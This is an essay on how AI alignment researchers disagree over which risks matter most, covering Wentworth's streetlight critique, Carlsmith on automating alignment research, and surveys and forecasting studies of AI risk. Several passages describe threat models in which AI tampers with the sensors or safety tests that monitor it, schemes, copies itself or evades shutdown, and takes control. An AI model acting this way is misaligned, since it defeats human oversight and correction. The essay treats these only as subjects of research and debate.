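Conjecture paused the project. Participants and moderators had enjoyed the discussions, but organising them had taken a lot of time, and Conjecture was disappointed by the resistance. It concluded that it didn't have enough standing in the field and encouraged someone with more standing to try again.

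Gaps like these can make a common view look rare. Imagine 100 alignment researchers, 60 at AI companies and 40 elsewhere. Suppose 70% of the company researchers think gradual failure of oversight is the main threat, but only 30% of the others do. Then 54 of the 100 hold that view, a small majority. If all 40 outside researchers state their views publicly but only ten company researchers do, about 19 of the 50 public opinions (38%) will be that gradual failure is the main threat. Nobody knows which way the real public record is skewed, because that depends on the views of people who haven't spoken publicly.

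It probably underrepresents the people whose work most often draws the streetlight charge. Researchers at AI companies can study the newest models, which gives them more tractable problems to work on. They may also have reasons for their choices that they can't explain in public, and critics who don't hear those reasons may conclude that there are none.

### What company staff said publicly in 2025 and 2026

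Some researchers at AI companies now speak bluntly about the danger. Fortune (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning about AI companies, and that two current employees had publicly confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that people there "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. Such statements would have been hard to imagine from the company that Conjecture's contacts described in 2022.

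Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote at length about his doubts and his support for strong, coordinated limits on AI capabilities. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it and stressed that he spoke only for himself. He expected to be more outspoken about misalignment and regulation than most of his new colleagues, and was prepared to leave if he lost too much of his freedom to speak.

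Research papers seem to have become harder to publish at DeepMind. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who left for Anthropic in 2025, wrote in *career update* that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he arrived. His complaint was about security and privacy research, so it doesn't show that DeepMind restricts opinions about risk. He also kept the details of his complaints private, which is another way a disagreement can go unrecorded.

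None of these statements is a risk ranking. In them, Hubinger confirmed that the danger is grave and Carlsmith said what he wanted done about it, but neither said how much of the risk he assigns to a sudden takeover, a slow loss of oversight or deliberate misuse. The nearest thing to a ranking from inside a company is still the DeepMind team's choice of a most likely threat model in November 2022. Companies may discourage such rankings, but researchers who are free to speak seldom give them either, so employers may have little to do with their absence.

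Companies' own positions also change. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collects statements by the companies' leaders. It records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for federal licensing of AI in 2023, but told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. An OpenAI researcher who repeated the company's 2023 position in 2025 could therefore have contradicted their employer.

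Existing legal protections would not help much if a researcher thinks the safety team is guarding against the wrong threat, because the researcher has no wrongdoing to report. Drew explained in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that US federal rules forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and that both California's AI law SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require protections for whistleblowers. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their whistleblowing policies for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), only OpenAI pointed to a public policy.

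## A charge that explains the researchers and not the risk, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, Wentworth looked for the one belief that separated him from Yudkowsky and the one that separated him from Christiano. That December, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, he assumed that most alignment researchers were streetlighting and tried to explain why.

He said that the post was not meant to convince people who disagreed. A kinder version, he said, would have argued against each researcher's reasons, but it would have been hundreds of pages long and nobody was going to write it. For those arguments he referred readers to a series of his own and to Soares's 2022 post on plans that miss the hard part. He apologised in advance for speculating about what went wrong in other people's heads and then telling them to argue somewhere else when they defended themselves. He admitted that this was unfair, but thought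 the subject too important to drop.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses ELK, Christiano's project of training one AI system to report what another knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right, and gets small but tangible results. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has made progress on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives, but funders can see the results, so Bob stays.

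Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, half of those on hard problems and a tenth of those on easy ones give up. After four years, about 3 people are left on the hard problems and 33 on the easy ones, so roughly 9% of the remaining researchers work on hard problems. The figures are the same whether the hard problems carry most of the risk or almost none of it.

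Wentworth thought AI companies select among theories in a similar way. In his story, a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI meets two safety experts. One has a theory that rules out racing, and the other has a theory that could be stretched to allow it. The company adopts the second theory, and the version that spreads among its staff allows racing even more readily.

He didn't think selection explained everything, because newcomers also drift towards easy problems before anyone has had time to select them. Carol, like Alice, studies ELK. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it, hiding the damage so that nobody can learn from it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she can't see where to start and goes back to something easier.

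Carol justifies her work later, if at all. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that the easier version is still useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often, Wentworth thought, she doesn't consider the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

He proposed recruiting people who would see how to approach the hard problems. He blamed effective altruism student clubs for bringing in too many ordinary science undergraduates, and wanted people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, in a community mostly separate from the present field. He later explained that knowing a lot of applied mathematics mattered more than raw intelligence, because people usually begin to understand a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something else they know.

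### Why a defender can't answer it

Wentworth wrote that someone who is flinching from a hard problem can always find a rationalisation, and that if you argue them out of one, "they'll promptly find another". Double crux cannot resolve this charge, because it needs a belief that would change the critic's mind if it turned out to be true, and the critic can already explain any belief the defender offers as a rationalisation. Bob could say that debate protects against a gradual failure of oversight, and that he puts 60% of the total risk there. He would have named a threat and given it a weight, which hardly anyone in the earlier exchanges did. But a critic who follows Wentworth would expect Bob to say something like this whether or not he had good reasons.

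If nearly everyone who flinches can produce a defence, and so can nearly everyone who has chosen well, then having one is almost no evidence of which group Bob is in. But his claim can still be true, because the share of the risk that comes from gradual failure doesn't depend on why he brought it up.

This form of charge also breaks one of Sabien's conditions for double crux, that each person assume the other has real reasons for their beliefs. Wentworth knew he was breaking something like that condition, so he apologised and told the researchers he was criticising that they were not his audience.

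There is still a good case for writing such a post. Selection can distort a field even when everyone in it reasons well and nobody has misjudged the risks, and arguing about threat models one at a time would never reveal the distortion. If people had to settle every technical dispute before discussing incentives, they would never get to the incentives. Wentworth was also careful to note that under his model the easy things might still turn out to be the right ones.

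Wentworth's claims about selection can also be checked, unlike claims about flinching, for example by comparing how long people working on hard and easy problems keep their funding. Nobody seems to have supplied those figures, but one commenter gave recruitment figures from MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. Only about 20% of the participants in its last four rounds had been undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups were its sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and a careers website. MATS is only one programme, and its figures don't show what people choose to work on after joining. But they count against his account of where the field went wrong, and so against part of his remedy.

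The evidence for the flinch is thinner. Wentworth mentioned a workshop where people had to plan complete solutions to puzzle-game levels before making a move. Participants apparently made simplifying assumptions, then insisted that the puzzle was impossible without them. A commenter who had spent about ten hours teaching people how to think had sometimes tried to induce Carol's blank wall. Pupils who hit it went quiet, and the commenter thought this was when the real thinking began.

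### Could he persuade them?

One commenter asked whether Carol's flinch happened at all, since people in alignment win respect for pointing out new difficulties. The commenter, who was socially close to Redwood Research, METR and Christiano's Alignment Research Center, said nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and about 90% were doing work that looked good for solving it. The commenter described these researchers as clever people who cared about the outcome, and argued that if their work obviously couldn't help, they would want to know and would probably have realised it already.

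The commenter therefore proposed testing whether Wentworth was right by seeing if he could convince these researchers that their plans were doomed. The commenter was fairly sure Wentworth couldn't.

The post's answer is that people who flinch will resist being convinced. The commenter granted this but found it surprising that they would resist valid arguments against every kind of useless work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who largely agreed with Wentworth, tried to explain how they might. He imagined someone attached to the idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a sealed system. To keep believing in it, this person has to deny that an AI could become vastly more capable than people. That denial also keeps them from seeing the flaws in other plans, such as releasing an AI in stages and recalling it if it misbehaves.

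Wentworth described something milder. In his experience, people whose work he criticised seldom denied that the problem existed. They told him that their research was still valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution or as a step towards something better. They were protecting the belief that their own work had high value. He added that it is hard to make research fit into a larger solution whose details nobody knows, and that they had done nothing to make theirs fit.

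That observation is helpful, but it doesn't distinguish people who avoid the hard problem from people who have thought it through. Cotton-Barratt responded this way in 2022, when he accepted that truthful AI would not solve the hard part of alignment and explained why he was working on it anyway. A researcher who has a useful part of a larger solution will also admit what it leaves unsolved and carry on.

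Benson-Tilsen and the commenter also disagreed about something that people could count. Benson-Tilsen suggested, admitting he had no citation, that more than 90% of the money for preventing an AI catastrophe went to people who did not seriously claim that their research would plausibly prevent one. The commenter thought nearly everyone made that claim. A third person, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years, found that the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things.

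They may all have been accurately describing the people they knew. The commenter conceded that universities and MATS could be very different from the organisations in that circle. It would have helped to agree on how many researchers avoid the main problem before arguing about why they do.

### Tractability, taste and homework

Other readers accepted the description but disputed that it was a fault. One wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was researchers correctly prioritising work by its tractability. This defence is consistent with the formula for a project's value.

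The same side made its own charge, that a theorist who refuses to give up may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter or can't be solved. Its reasoning was that theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are, so most of them must be wrong. One commenter guessed that such stubbornness had historically done as much harm as streetlighting, and cited the leading research plans of 2018, many of which had made little progress since. In Wentworth's story Alice was right to stop. He regrets that so few people like her ever find a way forward, but on this view some of those who carried on should have stopped too.

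Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected to how Wentworth made the charge. He had helped organise ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory that Wentworth had held up as an example of what the field should be. He replied with a parody of the passage about the chief executive. In the parody, a researcher called John must choose between careful engagement and provocative dismissal when writing criticism, and he chooses dismissal because engagement would require him to understand what other people are doing. Gietelink Oldenziel thought mathematical theory was neglected and perhaps crucial, but he also valued much of the experimental work that Wentworth had written off, including research on debate.

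Kosoy, the theorist who had divided the field into Poets and Prosers, liked the post better but offered a rival explanation for the shortage of theory. In Kosoy's account, MIRI pioneered theoretical work and then more or less declared defeat, which led many people to conclude that all such approaches were doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also tempted people to assume it was wrong, since there was no point in working if it was right. If this is correct, recruiting physicists would do less good than showing that theory has a future.

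A year later LessWrong's users reviewed the posts of 2024. Three reviews of this one give an idea of how it had aged:

- One reviewer gave it −4 points. This reviewer agreed that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy, but read 80% of the post as a man who likes physics complaining that the average researcher's taste differs from his.
- Another disliked the whole genre of diagnosing the mental defects of people who disagree with you, and found "recruit smarter people" an uninteresting answer.
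- The third found the account of flinching insightful and gave it +4. It would have earned +9 if Wentworth had not assumed that good work comes from confronting the big problem directly. People with well-developed taste, the reviewer thought, can also do great work by following their curiosity.

Calling the dispute a matter of "taste" makes it sound harder to settle than it is. A preference for physics-like research usually comes with beliefs, for example that a theory will hold for AI systems unlike any that exist today and that the results of experiments on present systems won't. These beliefs are about how much of a threat each kind of work removes, and people can argue about them.

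### Where the argument became more specific

The most productive exchange under *The Field of AI Alignment* began with Leo Gao, who was sympathetic to the charge but thought Wentworth was comparing the field with an impossible ideal. Gao gave the example of AI research, where experts in language and vision had insisted for years that neural networks picked up surface patterns and made no progress towards real understanding. They still held this view well into the era of GPT models, even as it became steadily harder to defend. Gao said that most work in any field is bad and that a few people do good work anyway.

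Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is bad, but he complained that in alignment the bad work also attracted the most attention and followers. He proposed telling good research from bad by asking whether it would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem and many other things had changed.

Gao answered that attention had been a poor guide in AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed Kaplan and colleagues' paper on how predictably language models improve with scale when it came out. He then applied Wentworth's standard to interpretability, which he thought might turn out to be either the approach that works or a dead end.

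Here Wentworth largely agreed with him. He said that interpretability had a culture much closer to the one he wanted, even though most of its output was bad. He would call it "plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment" if people had about ten times as much time as they seemed to have.

This claim is much narrower than the one he started with. It is about how fast a particular kind of research is moving, not about Carol's state of mind. Benson-Tilsen made a similar concession about the whole field. He thought the alignment researchers of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by streetlighting together, even if all their computers disappeared, but that this would take a really long time.

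Two of the harshest critics thought at least some of the work under the streetlight would lead to something useful, but too late. The time remaining would make a bad double crux, because Wentworth and another commenter could agree on when AI will become dangerous and draw opposite conclusions from it. The commenter argued that if it happens within about five years, researchers should stick to methods that suit existing AI, because the big companies won't adopt a completely new approach quickly. A better question for them is how likely anyone is to find a new approach and get a company to use it before AI becomes dangerous.

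### Ngo's history of the field

Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2021, later wrote a series of posts on how alignment research had lost its way. His version of the charge is harsher than Wentworth's because he thought much of the work had done harm. In *What just happened?* he wrote that alignment researchers had played a major role in making AI more capable, and argued that a "pragmatic" style of alignment had helped the three leading AGI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety.

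Much of his explanation is again about people. He described a habit of "jumping down the slippery slope", in which someone who thinks an outcome is inevitable decides that contributing to it hardly matters, and so brings it about sooner. He thought fear made this worse, because people desperate to save the world soon stop looking around. But he named people, told stories from his own career and listed his own failures, so readers had specific claims to dispute.

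He also set a standard that alignment research should have predictable effects on an enormous and unfamiliar change, and he thought only deep scientific concepts were known to hold up so far from where people developed them. By this standard, agent foundations was the only part of the field he considered reliably good to promote in general. He thought some interpretability research was building the right kind of understanding, but he couldn't clearly separate it from work that might make AI more capable, so he expected its effects to depend on the judgement and virtue of the people doing it. He took no strong stance on whether AI would go well or badly, and the standard does not depend on which threat is largest.

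The replies addressed Ngo's historical claims more than his psychological ones. Wei Dai, who had joined these debates in LessWrong's early days, objected that MIRI's own strategy had been no better. For years it had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo answered that this plan would at least have failed gracefully, since its first step was to understand agency. Another commenter offered a simpler hypothesis, that improving AI was much easier than aligning it and that warning people about AGI was bound to inspire some of them to build it. If so, Ngo would need to identify a better option that was available at the time before he could call what happened a mistake.

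Someone else doubted that intelligence was simple enough for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. He granted that some subjects have stayed messy, but thought it was hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody yet understands. This nearly reverses his 2018 comparison of intelligence with evolutionary fitness.

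A defender of mainstream research answered the related complaint that much of the field doesn't aspire to solve misalignment. The defender listed several lines of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. The defender said such work might solve the problem without anyone being able to know in advance that it had. Ngo's standard requires predictable effects, so the two disagreed about whether people need to know beforehand that an AI is safe or only need it to turn out to be safe.

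### Handing the hard problems to AI

One of Carol's rationalisations was that near-term AI would be able to solve the harder problems. This is a claim about the world, whatever her motive for making it, and it is close to the one Ngo called a crux in 2021.

It can also be a double crux for people who rank the risks in exactly the same way. In the invented dispute over two projects, suppose the defender adopts the critic's shares, with 70% of the risk in sudden failure. On those shares the theory project is worth 1.5% of the total risk and the oversight project 0.45%. The defender now adds that the oversight project would raise the chance of having AI researchers people can trust by 3 percentage points. Let p be the chance that such AI researchers would then prevent a sudden failure. The value of the oversight project becomes:

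0.7 × 3% × p + 0.45%

If the critic thinks p is 20%, the oversight project is worth 0.87%, and theory is still better. If the defender thinks p is 80%, the oversight project is worth 2.13% and is better than theory. The two are worth the same when p is 50%. Either person would change sides if they adopted the other's figure for p, without having to change their mind about which threat is largest.

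In January 2025 Wentworth said that more of the risk comes from AI work that looks right but is wrong than from AI that deliberately deceives people. Someone who believes this has reason to keep p low even for an AI that means well, because the AI could unknowingly hand over a bad solution and nobody would notice.

Carlsmith, then still at Open Philanthropy, examined the idea at length in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He considered AI that could do every mental task in the field at least as well as the best human experts. He was cautiously optimistic that people could build such AI safely without first making major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. He still expected superintelligent AI to bring further difficulties, since it would be more likely to scheme, harder for people to supervise and better at tampering with the evidence from safety tests.

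He also answered the worry that human checking would slow everything down. People could review the research as the AI produced it and step in only when they found a problem. That saves a lot of time, but it works only if they can recognise a problem when they see one. The plan therefore depends on the belief about checking that Wentworth had identified as his main difference from Christiano.

One reader called Carlsmith's cautious optimism an important crux and disagreed with it, but suspected that the two of them might be imagining AIs with different abilities. The reader was also mildly worried about an unintentional shell game. Someone who asks how people will make the first AI researchers trustworthy can be told that those systems need to do only limited tasks, and on asking who will then combine the pieces into a working plan, can be told that the AI will. Carlsmith replied that anyone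 with this worry should assume the more demanding case, in which the AI has to make and pursue coherent long-term plans, and that this would change little in his argument.

This is how the second step of double crux is supposed to work. The reader asked exactly what the AI would do, Carlsmith settled on a definition less convenient for him, and they ended up with a clearer disagreement than Wentworth could have had with Carol.

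### What ten solved problems show

AI systems now do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

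This supports the defender's case considerably. Carol hoped in 2024 that AI would take over part of the work, and it has since done part of it better than people with years of experience. If agents can do Bob's job, Bob is free to try Alice's. The work that made the agents trustworthy and useful would then deserve some credit for whatever he achieves.

The critic will point to the word "well-characterized" as evidence that the ten failures were clearly under the streetlight. People had already worked out what the failures were and how to measure them, which on Wentworth's account nobody can do for the problems that matter most. One commenter had warned under Wentworth's post that automated research would suffer from the same streetlight effect, because AI models would be much better at the standard kinds of safety work than at the core problems.

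Automation could also strengthen the selection that Wentworth described. Suppose 90% of a field's output concerns problems with a clear measure and 10% concerns problems without one. If agents increase the first kind tenfold and the amount of the second stays the same, the second falls to about 1% of output. Funders and newcomers would then have a harder time noticing it.

Both sides should therefore raise p for failures that someone has already defined, given this result. It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has defined, which account for most of the critic's 70%.

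In an experiment closer to the dispute, researchers could train an unusual fault into a model and ask the agents to find and repair whatever was wrong, without showing them the description or the score. A critic with p at 20% ought to raise it if the agents did almost as well as they did on the ten, and a defender at 80% ought to lower it if they improved whatever they could easily measure but missed the fault. The critic and defender would have to agree beforehand on how far to move, and Wentworth could still object that people know how to recognise a fault they planted.

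## Surveys and forecasting exercises that ask for the ranking directly

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 researchers who were asked in August 2020 to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios was the cause. Their answers rank the risks from different threats, which hardly anyone did in the dialogues, and the survey collected them without two-hour arguments.

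### Five scenarios and "other"

The survey went to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, at organisations such as MIRI and Open Philanthropy or independently, and 56% replied. It offered them five scenarios:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Influence-seeking: several AI systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all control of the future.
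- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war.

The second and third come from "What failure looks like", an essay by Christiano. Respondents could also put probability on "other scenarios".

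| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five scenarios | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

Many respondents had strong opinions that these averages don't show. Suppose six people each give 75% to a different option and 5% to each of the rest. Every option then has a mean of 16.7% and a median of 5%, though nobody thinks the options are equally likely. The real answers were less extreme, but 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. On average, a respondent's figure for the superintelligence scenario was 13 percentage points from the mean. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points.

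Probably only a few real people, like the critic in the invented dispute, put 70% of the risk on sudden failure. Three quarters of respondents gave the superintelligence scenario 20% or less. How strongly this counts against the critic depends on whether the influence-seeking scenario is also classed as sudden failure, which it could be. Someone who gave each scenario 20% would then have 40% on sudden failure, about the level at which the critic was undecided between the two projects.

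The median respondent assigned 50% of the total risk to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. On that figure, a project that removed 2% of the risk from misaligned AI would remove only 1% of the total, so a critic could make the streetlight charge against alignment research as a whole. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett similarly noted that researchers had examined the superintelligence scenario far more than the other four, although respondents thought it no likelier. Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

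Few respondents were sure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about fair dice). Most (69%) also said that their probability for the superintelligence scenario had fallen since they entered the field. Some may have lowered it because they came to think other catastrophes would happen first, without finding this one less plausible.

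One of the survey's authors told commenters to treat the results cautiously, as "signposts", partly because the scenarios could overlap. A commenter noticed that one question combined the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little. The author defended the combination but agreed that the instructions should have mentioned it.

The published results pool everyone's answers and don't show what each respondent worked on. Testing a streetlight charge would require each person's answers and research area, to see whether people who put most of the risk on gradual failures also work on them. The answers also predate ChatGPT by more than two years, and nobody seems to have asked the field the same question since.

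### Surveys of the total risk

Later surveys have mostly asked how dangerous AI is, rather than which danger is greatest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, attendees gave a mean probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answering nearly the same question gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The gap may partly reflect that the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and that AI had advanced since 2023. Both questions combine extinction and disempowerment, so even precise answers would be little help in deciding what to work on.

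Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. At most about ten of them worked on AI safety. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that anyone can switch off an AI that behaves badly. The other saw it as an agent that might escape control and tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

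Asking whether people agree with a statement is a poor substitute for asking how much weight they give each risk. In Field's results, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but the answers don't show how much danger those respondents saw or where they thought it came from.

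Field suspected that much of the scepticism came from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage, either one of three warnings or an ordinary news article, their views hardly changed.

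The free-text answers came closer to a ranking. One respondent said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it came from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harms to society, such as fake news and inequality. Another was more worried about unethical companies than about an evil AI. On a scale that measures belief that AI will develop its own drives, such people could look like sceptics even though they are worried about a different threat.

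### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration through April and May 2023 in which the institute tried to measure which facts would change people's minds.

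| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The estimates are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes control but leaves billions of people alive would not count, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover more likely. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the institute's summary of the study, thought the focus on extinction might be misleading and that extinction was perhaps five times less likely than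 some extremely bad outcome.

The participants argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

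Each side did learn what the other thought. In a final survey, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Soares and Armstrong had not reached that level of mutual understanding in 2022. Three of the eleven concerned participants were nonetheless dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

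### How the study scored a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. The staff turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, a participant estimated the chance c that the event would happen and the chance p₁ of catastrophe if it did. The staff then worked out p₀, the chance of catastrophe if it didn't, from the participant's overall estimate p:

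p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

In an example from the study, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15.7% if it doesn't, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%.

The score measures how much of her uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty of an estimate p is

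U(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty, U, is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Alice's expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.35 × U(28%) + 0.65 × U(15.7%), about 2% less than U(20%). An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would score 100%.

A score of 2% was good by the study's standards. The best 2030 question for the concerned group had a median score of 2.43%, and the best for the sceptics had 1.15%. The median score for each participant's own best question was higher, at 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing before companies release AI systems.

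Unlike CFAR's test for a crux, this score allows for small changes of confidence, as Lewis had wanted. An event that would be shocking but is very unlikely scores low. For example, the sceptics' median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they gave this about a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

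### Closing 5% of a gap

A second score measured how far an answer would bring two people together. The best question on this score was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the case of a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

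| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The study combines the two chances in the last row by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps, 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, is about 21.6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure and get 21.48, a result that would mean closing 5.35% of the original gap.

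Blake's view barely changes either way, so this is not a double crux in CFAR's sense. If testers find the dangerous abilities, the two will disagree more than before. They are likely to end up closer only because Yael will worry less if years pass and nobody finds them.

The narrowing also depends on their disagreement about what testers will find. Yael's 22.9% is an average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance. The expected gap is still 22.7 points if Yael is right about that chance, and 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. If two people agree on how likely some evidence is, they can't expect it to bring them closer, as long as the more worried of them would stay more worried either way. So a good crux by this measure is an event that one side expects and the other doesn't, and that would change at least one side's estimate.

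Blake was also less responsive than the typical sceptic, whose estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if testers found these abilities. But the typical sceptic saw only a 1% chance that testers would find them. Some of the concerned participants thought such a discovery would be bad news because dangerous AI would be closer, while others thought it would be good news because the tests would have worked in time.

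### Whose minds would have to change

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability) would have halved their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe.

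If three of the researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. This was also the question most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups, because the sceptics thought it very unlikely that the researchers would become less worried, and the concerned group would become more worried if the researchers didn't.

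This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that published dialogues will settle these disagreements. Four of the five took part in the exchanges of 2021 and 2022, and the concerned participants would apparently learn more from a change in the five's conclusions than from almost any event in the world. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because such a change would be a sign of surprising new evidence. An outsider can sensibly treat the five's opinions as evidence, but the five can't keep doing the same with each other's opinions, since somebody has to look at the underlying evidence first.

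The groups disagreed much less about the long run. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants a 40% chance, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing.

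### Applying the score to a ranking

Blake and Yael disagree about the total risk, but people in a streetlight dispute may agree that the total is high and disagree only about how it divides among particular dangers. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports that members of each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and leaves that disagreement for future work. Two concerned participants who both gave 25% could therefore have made streetlight charges against each other, and their main forecasts would not have revealed the disagreement.

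The same scoring would work on shares of the risk, such as those in the invented dispute over two projects. The double crux there was whether people will get less than a year's warning of AI that can overpower its overseers. Suppose the critic thinks such a short warning 80% likely and the defender 10%. With the critic's 30% after a long warning and the defender's 50% after a short one as before, the consistency rule gives the other two figures:

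| | Critic's share for sudden failure | Defender's share | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 70% | 10% | 60 |
| Warning is short | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Warning is long | 30% | 5.6% | 24.4 |

The combined chance of a short warning is 40%, so the expected gap is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 24.4, or about 27 points. Learning the answer would close more than half of the gap, and the two would back the same project whatever it was. In the real study, the best question closed about 5% of the gap. Real disputes may contain nothing like the invented crux. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* suggests this is because, if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

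### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

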